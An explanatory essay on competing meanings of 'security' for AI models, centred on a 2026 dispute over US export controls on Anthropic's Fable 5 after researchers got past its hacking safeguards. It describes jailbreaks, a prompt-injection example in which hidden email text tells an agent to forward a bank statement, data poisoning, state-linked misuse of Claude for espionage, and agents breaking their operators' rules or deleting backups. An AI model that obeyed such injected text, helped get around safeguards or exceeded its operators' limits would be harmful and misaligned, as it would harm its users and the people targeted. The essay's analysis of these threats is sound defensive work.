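# What "security" means for AI models, and how evaluations and vetting rules define it

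## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI model security covers attacks on AI models, attacks that people carry out using them, and harm that models do while acting on their own. Governments and developers agree that powerful models should be secure but disagree about what that requires. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 that barred every foreign national from using it. Anthropic, an American company, had released the model three days earlier. A company source told Axios that officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against using it for hacking, and that they cited a "national security threat" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found a few minor,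 previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

Both accounts can be true. The researchers did get past a protection, but the model may have given them nothing that an attacker didn't already have. Anthropic emphasized how little harm the method made possible. An administration official focused on the power of the underlying model, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. There is no settled definition that would resolve the disagreement. A computer scientist who works on malware wrote, in an essay that Westword reprinted, that it is difficult even to define the measures that would make models safe to use.

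### Models, agents and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it can lose that status within a year. It consists of model weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to an input. Someone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models over the internet. Some other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

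An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so it can take actions as well as write answers. For example, an agent can send an unwise email that a chatbot could only draft. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, gives everyday examples of agents working on their own for hours, writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping.

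Much of the argument over Fable concerned flaws in ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never meant to allow, and an exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. For example, a login page that accepts an empty password has a vulnerability, and a script that submits the empty password and downloads the customer list is an exploit. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them and attackers look for them to use them, and both may ask a model for the same thing. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask. The model once went further and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but found that every other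 model it tried could write the same demonstration.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic combines several: training the model to decline dangerous requests, controlling who gets access, monitoring past use, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Safeguards can change while the underlying model stays the same. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer. The question of whether "the model" is secure is therefore ambiguous, because it may refer to the weights alone or to the weights together with everything the developer has put around them.

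A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the instructions redirect the model against its user's wishes. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. If the agent complies, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, from the trade news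 site Executive Gov, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses of agents, along with unauthorised tool access and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure ability, testers often use a copy of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, because refusals would hide what it can do. They have to leave the safeguards on to measure how well the public is protected. The AI newsletter The Batch pointed out in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that Fable's scores without its classifiers describe a version the public cannot reach, and that its scores with them can go out of date because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. A model can score very high on hacking with its safeguards off and still give almost no help to would-be hackers with them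 on, so an official who has seen only the first result will view the model very differently from one who has seen only the second.

### The standard definition of information security

Computer security specialists had their own definition of security long before frontier models existed. They call a system secure when it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read or copy something. A developer loses confidentiality when an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission. A bank loses integrity in its fraud detector when a criminal slips mislabelled transactions into the training data so that the detector learns to approve his payments. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A hospital loses availability when attackers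 flood its transcription service with traffic and doctors can no longer dictate their notes.

US agencies have carried the definition over to AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 specialists to rehearse its response to an attack on an AI-enabled system. The exercise covered incidents that jeopardise "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system", of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

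The definition is easy to apply because it concerns the condition of the system under attack, but that also means it leaves out much of what worries governments about AI. If a criminal gets ransomware from a model, the model has leaked no secrets, nobody has altered it, and it is running normally. The breach happens later, on someone else's computers. CISA's wording was even narrower because an incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. That limit is sensible for an emergency drill, but read literally, it would exclude a theft in which someone only copies the weights, because the model would behave as before.

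### Four meanings of security

AI laws, tests and company policies use the word "security" in at least four ways. These differ mainly in the referent, meaning the person, system or state whose security is at issue.

1. Security of the model. The model, its weights and its data withstand people who try to steal, alter, misdirect or disable them. This is the information-security definition applied to AI, and the referent is the system together with its owner and users. Stolen weights, data poisoning and prompt injection all count as failures.

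2. Security from misuse of the model. People cannot use the model to do serious harm to others, for instance by breaking into their networks. The referent is anyone whom a user might attack. Evaluators ask how much uplift the model gives, which is the added success an attacker has with it compared with the tools available without it, and how well the safeguards hold that help back.

3. Control of the model's own actions. An agent stays within the limits that its operator has set, even when no attacker is involved. The referent is the operator and anyone whose systems the agent can reach. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind, which Executive Gov describes as cases where agents act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules, controls or safeguards.

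4. National security. The model does not threaten the interests of a particular state, and in some uses it serves them. The referent is the state, and its government is the judge. Officials may look at the model's hacking ability, at who has access to it, at the country it comes from, or at the terms on which its developer will supply the armed forces.

NIST makes some of these distinctions itself, but divides the categories differently. Slides for a NIST workshop on AI incidents describe one line of work on attacks on AI, within the scope of cybersecurity, and another on misuse and malfunction that covers harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". The slides put misuse and loss of control under the same heading, and either can harm national security. Real cases can also fall into more than one category. A jailbreak, for example, is an attack on a model's safeguards, usually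 carried out to misuse the model.

The distinctions still matter because a model can do well by one meaning and badly by another. A shop's small customer-service bot is poorly secured if a simple prompt injection can trick it into revealing other people's orders, but it would be of no use to a hacker who wanted help breaking into a power company. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is the opposite case. According to Westword, Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of Chinese state sponsorship had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. By that account, the spies were users of the model and did not have to steal or damage it.

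Control can fail without any bad actor. An agent that refuses every malicious request might still delete the only backups when its operator tells it to free disk space. Neither better protection against thieves nor a better classifier for hacking requests would prevent this. The ten federal practices deal with incidents during training and evaluation, when a model may not yet be public.

A national security designation can be unrelated to technical testing. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that barred defence contractors from using its models in government contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) traces the dispute to contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic sought exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Nothing in the article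 suggests that the models had done badly in a test. Anthropic saw the limits as protection against misuse, so the two parties could disagree about which of them the same clause made safer. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

### Who tests the models

Developers test their own models first. They know the systems best but have the most to gain from a release, so outside testers matter. Anthropic says that before Fable 5 came out, its internal teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. AISI is a British government body that evaluates frontier models, including those of American companies.

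Its nearest American counterpart is part of NIST and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

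The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, has a separate role under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The relevant section is titled "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", but the designation depends on what a model could do to other systems, not on how well it resists attack.

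Private evaluators make up the rest, and their share of the work may grow. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which an independent external auditor or evaluator would check each frontier developer's controls. Some findings also come from outside any formal programme. The report that set off the Fable dispute came from Amazon, a cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic.

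These bodies do not use the same standard for passing, and even one government can reach different judgements. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested both the original and improved versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The original safeguards were in place when the same government imposed its export controls. Anthropic, which benefits from CAISI's opinion, is the only public source for it. The two judgements need not conflict, since strong safeguards can still let something through and officials may have been concerned mainly with the underlying model.

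Under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (AI), and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. But the order applies the new term to everything that existing law counts as AI, according to its full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. Agencies need not rewrite older documents, so Executive Order 14409 still refers to AI, while the centre at NIST has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards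 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the centre sought public comment on a draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means what people outside the federal government still call AI.

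## Why the meaning of security is disputed

Political scientists have argued about the word "security" since the early Cold War. They were writing about states and armies, but their main finding also applies to AI models. People who call something secure usually don't say whose security they mean or how much of it they want, so listeners make different assumptions about both.

### Threat and fear

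Arnold Wolfers, a scholar of international relations, published the classic essay on the subject, *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, in 1952. He described security as the absence of threats to "acquired values", things someone already has and wants to keep, such as territory, independence or savings. For him, a country is objectively secure when nothing threatens what it has, and subjectively secure when its people don't fear losing it.

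A person can be safe without feeling safe, or feel safe while in danger. A householder may lie awake fearing burglars on a street that has had no break-ins for 20 years, while his neighbour sleeps soundly behind a lock that any burglar could open. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, explains that Wolfers wanted to allow for such mistakes. A state can wrongly believe itself secure, or it can exaggerate a danger, in which case the sensible policy may be to reduce the fear.

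Governments can overestimate or underestimate the security risks of AI models. A jailbreak demonstration can alarm officials even if the method gives a real attacker nothing new. Officials can also feel reassured because nobody has broken a model, even if nobody competent has tried.

Baldwin replaced Wolfers' phrase with "a low probability of damage to acquired values". In his example, a building code doesn't prevent earthquakes, but it makes them less likely to destroy a house, so it adds to security even though the threat is unchanged. The change matters for AI because much of the protection against a dangerous model lies outside the model, where tests of the model alone will miss it. If a hospital keeps offline backups, for example, ransomware does less damage there, regardless of who wrote it or what tool they used.

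### Whether the concept can be settled at all

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people can reasonably disagree about some concepts and will never stop doing so. Democracy is a common example. One person cares most about fair elections and another about equal participation, and no fact about elections or participation could show that only one of them is using the word correctly. Some scholars, including Barry Buzan, consider security essentially contested too. Gallie set seven conditions for such concepts, and security meets some much better than others.

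1. The concept must express approval of an achievement. Gallie's illustration was a sporting champion, since to call a team the champions is to say that it plays better than the rest. Whether security qualifies depends on the user. Baldwin notes that neorealists, who think states compete for security above all else, treat the more secure state as the more successful one. Wolfers disagreed, because some states would rather gain new things than protect what they have. In announcements about AI models, "secure" is nearly always praise.

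2. The achievement must have several parts. Security does. Even the narrow definition that computer specialists use has three, confidentiality, integrity and availability.

3. People must be able to weigh the parts differently. They can. A hospital might put availability first and an intelligence agency confidentiality.

4. The concept must allow for changes that nobody can predict. Security does, since no one in 1956 could have listed prompt injection among the threats.

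5. Each party must know that others dispute its use of the word, and must defend its own use against theirs. This is mostly untrue of security. Baldwin found that writers on the subject often gave no definition and ignored the definitions of their rivals. In the public accounts of the Fable dispute, Anthropic and the US government argued over how serious the bypass was, and neither defended a definition of "secure".

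6. All parties must accept the authority of one original example. They don't. Computer specialists start from a machine that intruders must not enter, and defence officials start from a country that enemies must not conquer.

7. It must be plausible that the competition between users sustains or improves what the original example achieved. Without an agreed example, there is nothing for the competition to improve.

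Gallie added the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from concepts that people are merely confused about. Security meets neither, which supports Baldwin's conclusion that it is "a confused or inadequately explicated" concept. Baldwin reached that conclusion on other grounds, since he examined only the conditions about approval and open dispute.

The difference has practical consequences. On the strongest reading of Gallie, there are no grounds for preferring one definition of security to another, so a government could do no better than impose its own. If people are merely confused, they can reduce the confusion by saying what they mean. On a weaker reading of Gallie, some definitions are better than others but none is best. Baldwin accepts that his method is compatible with this reading, but he rejects contestedness as an excuse for leaving a term vague, because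 each party to one of Gallie's disputes claims to understand the concept more precisely than the others do.

### Seven questions about "this model is secure"

Baldwin's remedy is to specify whose security is meant and which values are to be protected. That is enough to define security, but choosing between policies also requires specifying how much security is sought, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and over what period.

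Suppose four people each say "this model is secure". The first works for the developer and guards the weights. The second is an official who worries about hackers using the model. The third runs a company that has given an agent access to its files, and the fourth buys software for a defence ministry. They might answer Baldwin's questions as follows.

| Question | Developer guarding the weights | Official worried about hackers | Company running an agent | Defence ministry buying the model |
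|---|---|---|---|---|
| For whom? | The developer and its customers | Anyone a user might attack | The company and anyone whose systems the agent can reach | The state |
| For which values? | Secret weights and a working service | Money, private data, power and water supplies | Intact files and authority over the agent | Military strength and political independence |
| How much? | Only a well-funded state could steal the weights | Attackers gain little they couldn't get elsewhere | The agent makes fewer serious errors than a careful employee | The model works in wartime |
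| From what threats? | Intruders, spies and dishonest staff | Criminals and hostile states with access | The agent's own errors and overreach | Rival states, or a supplier that withdraws |
| By what means? | Locked-down servers and few copies | Refusals, classifiers and restricted access | Narrow permissions and monitoring | Contract terms and government testing |
| At what cost? | Slower research | Refusals of honest defenders' requests | More human checking | Fewer willing suppliers |
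| Over what period? | Until the model is obsolete | Until defenders repair the flaws it can find | As long as the agent runs | Decades |

All four could be telling the truth about the same model. The contrast is especially clear for open-weight models. Nobody can steal weights that the developer gives away, so the first column hardly applies. The second column becomes more demanding, because the developer can't recall the copies or stop their owners from removing the safeguards.

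How much security is enough is especially hard to settle because the word sounds absolute. Baldwin quotes the American general Jacob Devers, who said that a nation is either secure or insecure and that half secure is "not secure at all". Baldwin replies that absolute security is unattainable, so planners still have to decide how much to aim for. The same is true of AI safeguards. If Anthropic is right that no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, every model would fail Devers's standard, and the standard would not help anyone choose between them.

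Scholars also disagree about how much to give up for security. Some hold that it comes before every other goal, since people can't enjoy anything else without it. Baldwin points out that the same is true of breathable air, drinkable water and food, yet nobody devotes all their resources to any one of those. The more security people have, the less they should give up for a little more. For example, a classifier that blocks most requests for ransomware may be well worth having, but a stricter one may not be if it blocks only a few more and also stops a hospital's technicians from checking their own network.

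The best way to provide security can change with the time period considered. Baldwin writes that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect someone from the neighbours this week, but befriending them may be better in the long run. Similarly, keeping a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities away from everyone protects faulty software for now, but giving it to the people who maintain that software might leave attackers less to exploit next year.

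Baldwin thinks that clear communication usually requires answering only four of the seven questions: whose security, which values, how much, and against which threats. The other three are necessary when comparing policies. He also warns against very broad answers. If national security covers threats to everything a state values, it becomes almost the same as the national interest and can hardly distinguish one goal from another. Of the four speakers, the defence buyer is most at risk of defining security this broadly, because nearly any feature of a model or its maker could affect a country's strength.

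### What the label does

Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked instead what happens when someone calls an issue a matter of security, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, known as securitisation theory, the speaker is performing an act, much as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise".

Securitisation begins when a speaker, usually one with some authority, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something, such as a state, and that the threat justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or bypassing the usual debate. The issue becomes securitised only if the audience accepts this claim. For example, a health minister can treat a flu outbreak as a problem of hospital beds and budgets. If he instead persuades the public that the outbreak endangers the nation, he may be able to close the borders within a day.

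The Fable controls partly fit this pattern. Officials spoke of a "national security threat" and acted within three days of the model's release. But export controls are an established legal power, so the government did not have to step outside the law. The theory is deliberately limited to explaining how an issue comes to count as a threat, so it can't be used to determine whether Fable put anyone in danger.

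People compete for the label "security" because issues that carry it tend to get money and urgent attention, and to escape ordinary scrutiny. For that reason, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to see issues return to normal politics. A year before their book appeared, Baldwin similarly observed that over the previous half-century governments had used security to justify suspending civil liberties and going to war.

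### Disagreements about facts, values and words

Baldwin complained that people present disagreements about facts and values as disagreements about concepts, which makes their concepts seem further apart than they are. The dispute over Fable included disagreements about facts, values and concepts, and a better test could settle only the factual ones.

The factual disagreement was about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Testers can answer this by comparing how Fable with the bypass and other public models without one perform on the same tasks. Anthropic reported such a comparison for the one exploit the Amazon researchers obtained. Someone without a stake in the answer could repeat it on more tasks.

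The parties may also have disagreed about values. Even if testers agreed exactly on how much the bypass helped attackers, one official might consider the risk acceptable because the same model helps many more defenders, while another might not. They might also disagree about whether a foreign company's loss of access should count as a harm at all. Officials can use tests to learn what each choice would involve, but they would still have to decide which they prefer.

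The parties disagreed about whether a very capable model with strong safeguards counts as "secure". No experiment could answer that, because the disagreement was about what the word means. The parties can settle it by agreeing on a definition, or by dropping the word and stating separately what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

A single statement about security can mix a factual claim, a judgement about risk and a choice of words. When an official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, he was making a factual claim about what those models could do. Where to set that bar was a judgement about how much risk to accept, and calling everything above it a national security threat was a choice of words. Testers also have to know which meaning of security they are testing before they can design a test. Otherwise, they may accurately measure security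 in a different sense from the one they were asked to assess.

### Safety and security

Many people who write about AI use "safety" where others use "security", and Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the two concepts by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

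They explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might change a few characters by accident. To catch this, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that the message has changed. The checksum is a safety measure. It doesn't stop an adversary, Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a security measure, such as a code calculated with a key that only she and Bob know.

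The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because attackers adapt to defences. Suppose an agent misreads one harmless email in 10,000 and does something damaging as a result. A company might accept that error rate. But an attacker who discovers which wording causes the error can send it every time, and the average rate is then a poor guide to the risk. A system can therefore do well in ordinary use and badly under attack. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking.

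In the earlier example of prompt injection, an attacker hides a line in an email telling an agent to forward a bank statement, and the agent obeys. Lin and colleagues count this as a security breach under their criterion because the attacker acted deliberately. They add that a flaw in safety, such as an overly trusting model, can make the breach easier.

Now suppose there is no attacker. A manager emails an employee, "Please send the draft contract to the client once legal has approved it." The employee asks her agent to summarise her messages, and the agent reads the sentence as an order and sends the contract immediately. As before, the agent failed to distinguish its user's instructions from text it was reading. But nobody meant any harm, so this would be a safety failure. The record of the agent's actions might look much the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out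 what the sender intended before deciding which kind of failure it was.

The criterion therefore works well for choosing a type of test, since testers need to know whether to simulate accidents or an attacker, but less well for assigning a defect to a team. If a company has a safety team for accidents and a security team for attacks, each could reasonably leave this flaw to the other. The criterion also treats it as a safety problem when agents break their operators' rules with no adversary involved, although US security agencies have issued guidance on such agents.

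Misuse is also hard to classify. When a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call it a security failure. If the model has no safeguards and writes the code when asked, the criminal's bad intentions still suggest a security problem. But he has not attacked the model, so their formal definition of security does not cover the case. Their definition of safety does not fit well either, because he intends the harm. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they cite, avoids the problem by treating malicious use as part of safety.

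#### The older engineering meaning

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers have taken over the terms of safety engineering and loosened their meaning. Power station and aircraft engineers call a system safe if it does not endanger its surroundings. They judge this for a specific use and setting, against a limit set in advance. At the strictest of the four standard levels that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a protective function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

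Khlaaf and West care as much about who sets the limit on risk as about what the limit is. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with calculating the risk, and society then decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now both calculate the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

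Khlaaf and West give the "safety case" as an example of the change in vocabulary. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It shows that the system meets a target set elsewhere. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this by using a safety case to help set the target. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which shows little about how an organisation would handle an attack.

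Khlaaf and West think these changes have made safety easier to dismiss. US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

Khlaaf and West's strongest point is that an outside examiner can't check a developer's promise not to cause a "catastrophe" unless the developer says what would count as one and how unlikely it must be. But their alternative is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. An engineer can assess a reactor for its intended use, but millions of people use the same model for purposes its developer never listed. Khlaaf and West also describe many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, which now looks too dismissive in cybersecurity. By November 2026, companies had disclosed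 that their models were involved in real cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

#### Safety as all harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broader definition of AI safety, which would cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Such harm includes agents that escape control and AI systems that help terrorists, as well as biased hiring software and leaks of private data.

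They reject two narrower views of AI safety, one that restricts it to catastrophes caused by future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the engineering view would exclude work that clearly aims to prevent harm but uses other methods, such as proposals to license large models. They accept that many researchers already endorse the broad definition, but observe that these researchers often treat bias and privacy as part of another field. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are using the manifest concept, and the one that guides their decisions the operative concept.

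Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition largely on practical grounds. How a field is defined affects which projects get funded and which experts governments consult. Officials who think AI safety is only about catastrophes may never hear from someone who studies discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

Defining safety as the prevention of all harm has the same drawback that Baldwin saw in very broad definitions of national security. It can define a field of research, but an evaluator can't use it to decide what to measure. It also makes most security work a part of safety, because theft, hacking and sabotage all cause harm. A government that adopted this definition could not replace "safety" with "security" without leaving out some kinds of harm.

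### How two institutes changed their names

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including people using AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

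Kyle presented the change as a renewed focus and said that the institute's work would stay the same. That may well have been true for the staff who were already testing models for dangerous capabilities. But on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the government had excluded a real kind of harm from the institute's remit. Khlaaf and West argue, on different grounds, that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards is a mistake even for national security, because the two interact. They also mention the British institute among the bodies that test general capabilities, and say they would prefer tests of a system in a stated use.

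Under President Biden, the US institute was called the AI Safety Institute and said it existed to advance the "understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In late May 2025, the Trump administration still planned to keep "safety" in the name, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

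Lutnick's reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and that the centre would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory. It is less contradictory if Lutnick meant a pretext by "national security" in the first quotation and a real danger in the second, but he did not explain how to tell the two apart.

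The Commerce Department gave the new centre six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test for capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
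- look for vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors
- coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help to ensure US dominance of international standards

Three of the four meanings of security appear in this list. The first task is about protecting models from attackers, the second is mainly about misuse, and most of the others serve US interests. The fourth meaning, control of a model's own actions, is almost absent. The phrase "covert, malicious behavior" appears only in the task on adversaries' systems, although an American agent can exceed its instructions just as easily. Bias, privacy and consumer protection are not on the list.

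Observers disagreed about how much changed when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* took the new name as a sign of a shift from "safety" towards rapid development. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw mostly continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

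Each reading has some support. A safety institute might have been expected to run the same tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But a body whose job is to understand and reduce risk does not obviously need to fight foreign regulation, and a body with both jobs may hesitate to publish findings that foreign regulators could use.

The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, becoming CAISSI after the "super intelligence" order. The order's stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term was coined. The Hindustan Times reported that the order was also meant to improve the technology's public image, at a time when 71% of respondents in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The centre's remit did not change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in almost the same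 words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The new term "super intelligence" is far less precise than it sounds because it keeps the old legal meaning of "AI". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. This would seem to include ordinary spam filters. Mondaq also warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards and state laws.

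Changes in the centre's management may matter more than its name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published on 12 October, relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual allocation was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

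Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His complaint fits the account given by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how to make a model write exploits would also help attackers. That risk justifies withholding the method, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know whether a model passed.

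## Security of the model against attackers

In the information-security sense, security means protecting the model, its weights and the data it handles from attackers, who are usually outsiders but may include dishonest employees. This meaning excludes accidents and misuse by the model's own users.

### NIST's classification of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals are to breach availability, integrity and confidentiality (which it calls "privacy", as most researchers in the field do). The fourth is "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's limits on a model's answers, for example with a jailbreak that unlocks help with hacking.

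They also record what the attacker has to control, which largely determines who can attempt each attack. For example, anyone with an account can send a model questions, and anyone who knows an email address can send text to an agent that reads that inbox.

| Attack | Property it breaks | What the attacker needs | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Confidentiality | A way into the developer's computers, buildings or staff | The strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
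| Data poisoning and backdoors | Mainly integrity | Control of some training data, or of the model before its buyer gets it | How often the trigger works, and whether the model otherwise behaves normally |
| Extraction of private data | Confidentiality | The ability to question the model | How many secrets come out, or how strongly the model favours them |
| Prompt injection | Any of the three | Control of something the model reads | Successful attacks divided by attempts |

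Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary break-ins to existing cybersecurity classifications. Their scheme therefore excludes bribing an engineer for the weights, but it includes reconstructing part of a model from its answers. They also do not specify how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the model is used.

### Theft of the weights

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use once stolen. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

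RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
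| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

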